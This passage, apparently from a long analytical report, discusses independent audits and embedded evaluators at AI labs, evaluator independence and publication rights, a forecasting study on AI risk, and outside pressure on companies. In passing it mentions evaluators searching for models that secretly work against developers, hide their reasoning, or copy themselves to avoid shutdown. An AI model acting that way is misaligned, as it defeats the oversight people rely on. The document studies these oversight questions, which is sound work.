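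Brundage and colleagues distinguish four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. The first is the best anyone achieves now. The second, which they want for leading companies soon, covers the whole company and relies less on its own statements. The third and fourth aren't feasible yet, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth. Even a good audit today therefore takes some of the company's statements on trust.

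To check whether a company follows its own safety framework, Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm, which knows how to check procedures, with a firm that understands AI models. They note that employees sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, though others censor themselves. Since OpenAI's dismissals in October, employees there seem more likely to censor themselves than to speak openly. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Mikita Balesni said former colleagues were afraid that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders.

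Companies have a fair objection to letting reviewers in, because each reviewer is another way for secrets to leak. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. METR disclosed two incidents of its own this year. Attackers stole a key to public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Banks and cloud companies face the same problem and still admit auditors, under rules about who may read what.

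It is harder to stop payment from biasing auditors. An auditor that depends on a lab for its next contract is in a similar position to the auditors in Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, who favoured their clients even in their private judgements. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving between auditing and industry, and work on standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also call for new ways to pay auditors.

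In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested an alternative in a field experiment published in 2013. They assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory as meeting the pollution limit when it didn't, and the factories went on to pollute less. Labs could pay into a similar pool, but their auditors' work would be harder to check because there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is aligned.

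The science is weak in other ways too. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure test results mean much outside the test's particular settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said results get less accurate as systems become more complex. An auditor can check how often a model hid its reasoning last month, or whether a safeguard was late. These facts bear on the disagreement between Hubinger and Leike, but they can't settle what a superintelligence would do.

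Some of the people calling for audits would also profit from them. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) rank auditing protocols seventh among the ten most important needs in AI security, and three of them work for a company that sells audits to labs. They disclosed this conflict of interest and gave their peer reviewers the full disclosure with instructions to look for its influence on the paper, which is more useful than only publishing the disclosure.

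### Embedded evaluators since September

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Amodei compared the idea to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside banks.

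Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people who said that on 5 October both companies were still negotiating for strict control over what evaluators could publish, although Amodei had said there should be none. More than 200 researchers, including Hinton, signed a letter demanding that evaluators control their own findings. Anthropic had softened its position by 8 October, and it says the earlier account does not describe all of its talks.

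A week later Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had started work. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. On 16 November OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

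| Evaluator | Company | Main task | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Assessing risks, incidents and safety practices | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute in public |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | Reviewing the biological and chemical weapons chapter of a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Looking for models that secretly work against their developers | Two reports, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
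| METR | OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and testing the monitoring | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Transluce | OpenAI | Judging how well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Its findings, after OpenAI removes confidential information |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Studying what happens inside models during training | Some lessons, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

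METR's work at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei promised, but the ban on seeing a model's architecture could matter. The dispute over readable reasoning at OpenAI was about how developers design a model, and METR might find it hard to explain a similar change at Anthropic without seeing the design.

OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance, and no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward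 overpromise". OpenAI answers that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other employees and that it expects to deepen the work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz sensibly welcomes the choice of evaluators, since nobody forced OpenAI to admit them, but says that this isn't what Altman promised.

An evaluator's right to publish mainly affects how much people should be reassured when no fault is reported. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous fault. An evaluator would report the fault 70% of the time if it exists, and would report one by mistake 5% of the time if it doesn't. If the evaluator can publish freely and reports no fault, the reader's estimate should fall to 3.4%. If the company blocks half of all fault reports and the reader hears of none, the estimate should fall only to 6.9%, which is no more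 reassuring than the lab researcher's statement in the first example. A published fault report should raise the estimate to 61% in both cases.

The right to announce a redaction is nearly as important as the right to publish, because readers can then tell whether an evaluator found no problems or was blocked from reporting them. METR has this right at Anthropic. Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI can't ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

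Apollo's most awkward restriction is that it can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. This rule guards against gossip, but it makes Coxon's claim that executives express fear in private very hard to check. An evaluator who heard an executive express such fear would struggle to establish it independently, so the company would have to confirm that its own leaders had been less than frank.

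SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too friendly with the labs and too dependent on their permission. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre where some lab staff also work. Gyges notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would normally have to step aside. METR also has less authority than a bank supervisor, because Anthropic can send it away and a bank can't do that to its supervisor. Sending METR away would lead everyone to ask what it had found, but Anthropic might accept that if the finding were bad enough.

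The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack shows some of how this dependence works. METR and Redwood had planned two days at OpenAI but needed six, and they got a fuller set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stand by the findings. They also admitted that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced how they wrote and redacted it. This suggests that such reports will probably be a little milder than the evidence warrants.

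Financial ties raise further doubts about the other evaluators. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they assess, yet its first partner was Accenture, a consultancy that makes its money by helping businesses adopt AI. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. Mowshowitz mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which makes it harder for any one lab to deprive it of resources, but it acknowledges that it has also used free computing credits from AI companies.

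Gyges worries that METR's friendships with people at the labs will make it too lenient. Those friendships may also make it too worried, since many people at METR and the labs share the same fears about AI. METR doesn't simply confirm those fears, though. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that it recently questioned the method behind an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. But every evaluator in the table is there to find dangers, so a risk sceptic such as Heidy Khlaaf, with the same access, might catch exaggerations that the others miss.

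### A debate between worried experts and sceptics

Access helps when people disagree about facts inside a lab. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether long discussion could reduce a disagreement about the risk of extinction from AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for the study, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group were specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

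Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. They were forecasting whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median forecast before | Median forecast after |
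|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The worried group's median forecast was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times at the end. This narrowing overstates the effect of the debate, because three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to politicians and the public starting to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4.

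Both groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so ignorance of the other side doesn't explain the result. They passed something close to the restatement test, and doing so hardly changed their minds. Both groups also expected powerful AI, giving about a 90% chance that by 2100 it would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

The two groups differed over what would follow and how fast. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 40% among the worried and 30% among the sceptics. Many of these sceptics therefore thought AI would probably go well for a long time, without thinking it was safe.

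Participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions with answers due by 2030 that would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would close only about 5% of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. The averaging rule in the first example helps explain why the figure is so small. A consistent forecaster can't expect new evidence to move her in a particular direction, so each side could expect only the other to move closer.

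Different habits of thought also contributed to the disagreement. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. The worried group also gave more weight to arguments with many steps. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued about whether this was bias. One asked whether the worried participants trusted such arguments on other subjects or only on AI, which is the same-standard test. Another replied that anyone predicting a break with history needs a long argument, because past events can't support the prediction. A critic answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them. He added that people in AI safety would be among the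 most important in history if they were right, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimate of the risk to 2%.

The critic has a point, but the sceptics' habits have also led to a bad forecast. In the institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave it 8.6%, and it happened in July 2025. This counts against trusting superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will kill anyone.

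For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this was mostly because participants trusted their peers to have noticed something important, rather than because they wanted to fit in. That is reasonable for one person, but if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group's views can stay the same for a long time.

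The study had only 22 hand-picked participants and no comparison group, so it can't show how researchers in general would react. A journal has since published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025). The debate took place before AI agents had attacked a real company. The sceptics had said that theoretical arguments didn't persuade them but that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would. Asking the same 22 people for new forecasts would cost almost nothing and would show whether the sceptics meant what they said.

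No frontier lab appears to have run such a debate with its own staff. A lab could easily spare the time, since twenty researchers spending 50 hours each would use 1,000 hours, about half of one person's working year. It could choose them at random from both the alignment teams and the teams that train models, and have an outside organisation collect their forecasts anonymously. It could also invite a few outside sceptics and give them access to unreleased models under a confidentiality agreement, to see whether this changes their minds. The organisers could check whether opinions moved less among people with more unvested shares. If opinions changed little, as in 2023, outsiders would at least learn whether the two sides inside the lab understood each other.

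### Pressure from journalists and campaigners

Debates and embedded evaluators depend on the labs' consent. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, thinks outsiders should press the companies much harder. He wants more investigative journalists, more experts who explain in public what companies are doing wrong, and more staff who object loudly or resign. He says such pressure has achieved a lot for modest effort, partly because many people at the labs want to do the right thing and partly because the companies are afraid of losing them.

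Wiblin's main example is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been sharing privately. By his account, the government could have stopped a company from training a dangerous model only if the Commerce Secretary persuaded one court in Washington that the risk was imminent and that nothing milder would work. The order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden much of the AI law in California, Illinois and New York. Wiblin found this odd coming from a company whose chief executive is so worried about AI. He accepts that Anthropic had reason to fear giving a hostile administration wide powers, but says the draft could have left more power with the states.

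After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part on state law, though Wiblin thinks its changes don't go far enough. Amodei admitted that the company could have handled the matter better. He also replied at length to Nathan Calvin, a campaigner who had questioned what Anthropic stood for, and listed decisions that had lost the company money or goodwill. The episode is useful evidence because the laws people ask for reveal something about their beliefs. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly is hard to reconcile with a safeguard that almost nobody could use.

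The usual objection to journalists and campaigners is that they don't know what they are talking about because they haven't seen the newest models. This is a strong objection to their claims about what those models can do, since an outsider who tests a public model may be several months behind, which has been a long time this year. It is much weaker when they criticise how a company behaves. Journalists didn't need access to the newest models to discover OpenAI's exit agreements or the missing 20% of computing power.

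Insiders who say "you would be worried if you had seen what I have" can make that claim checkable. A researcher could write a dated prediction of what an unreleased model will turn out to do, and leave the prediction with METR until the company releases the model or describes it publicly. A few correct predictions would give outsiders more reason to trust the researcher than repeated hints would.

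Courts can get evidence that journalists can't. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general said that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. His claim is so far only an accusation, but a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, including any warnings from its staff.

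Pressure can also make insiders less honest. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan for superintelligence was among the most informative things anyone at a lab has said this year, and many people dismissed it as marketing. If researchers find that speaking frankly brings only trouble, fewer will do it, and outsiders will learn less. Campaigners would do better to save their hardest attacks for broken promises and hidden results, and to encourage admissions, even unwelcome ones.
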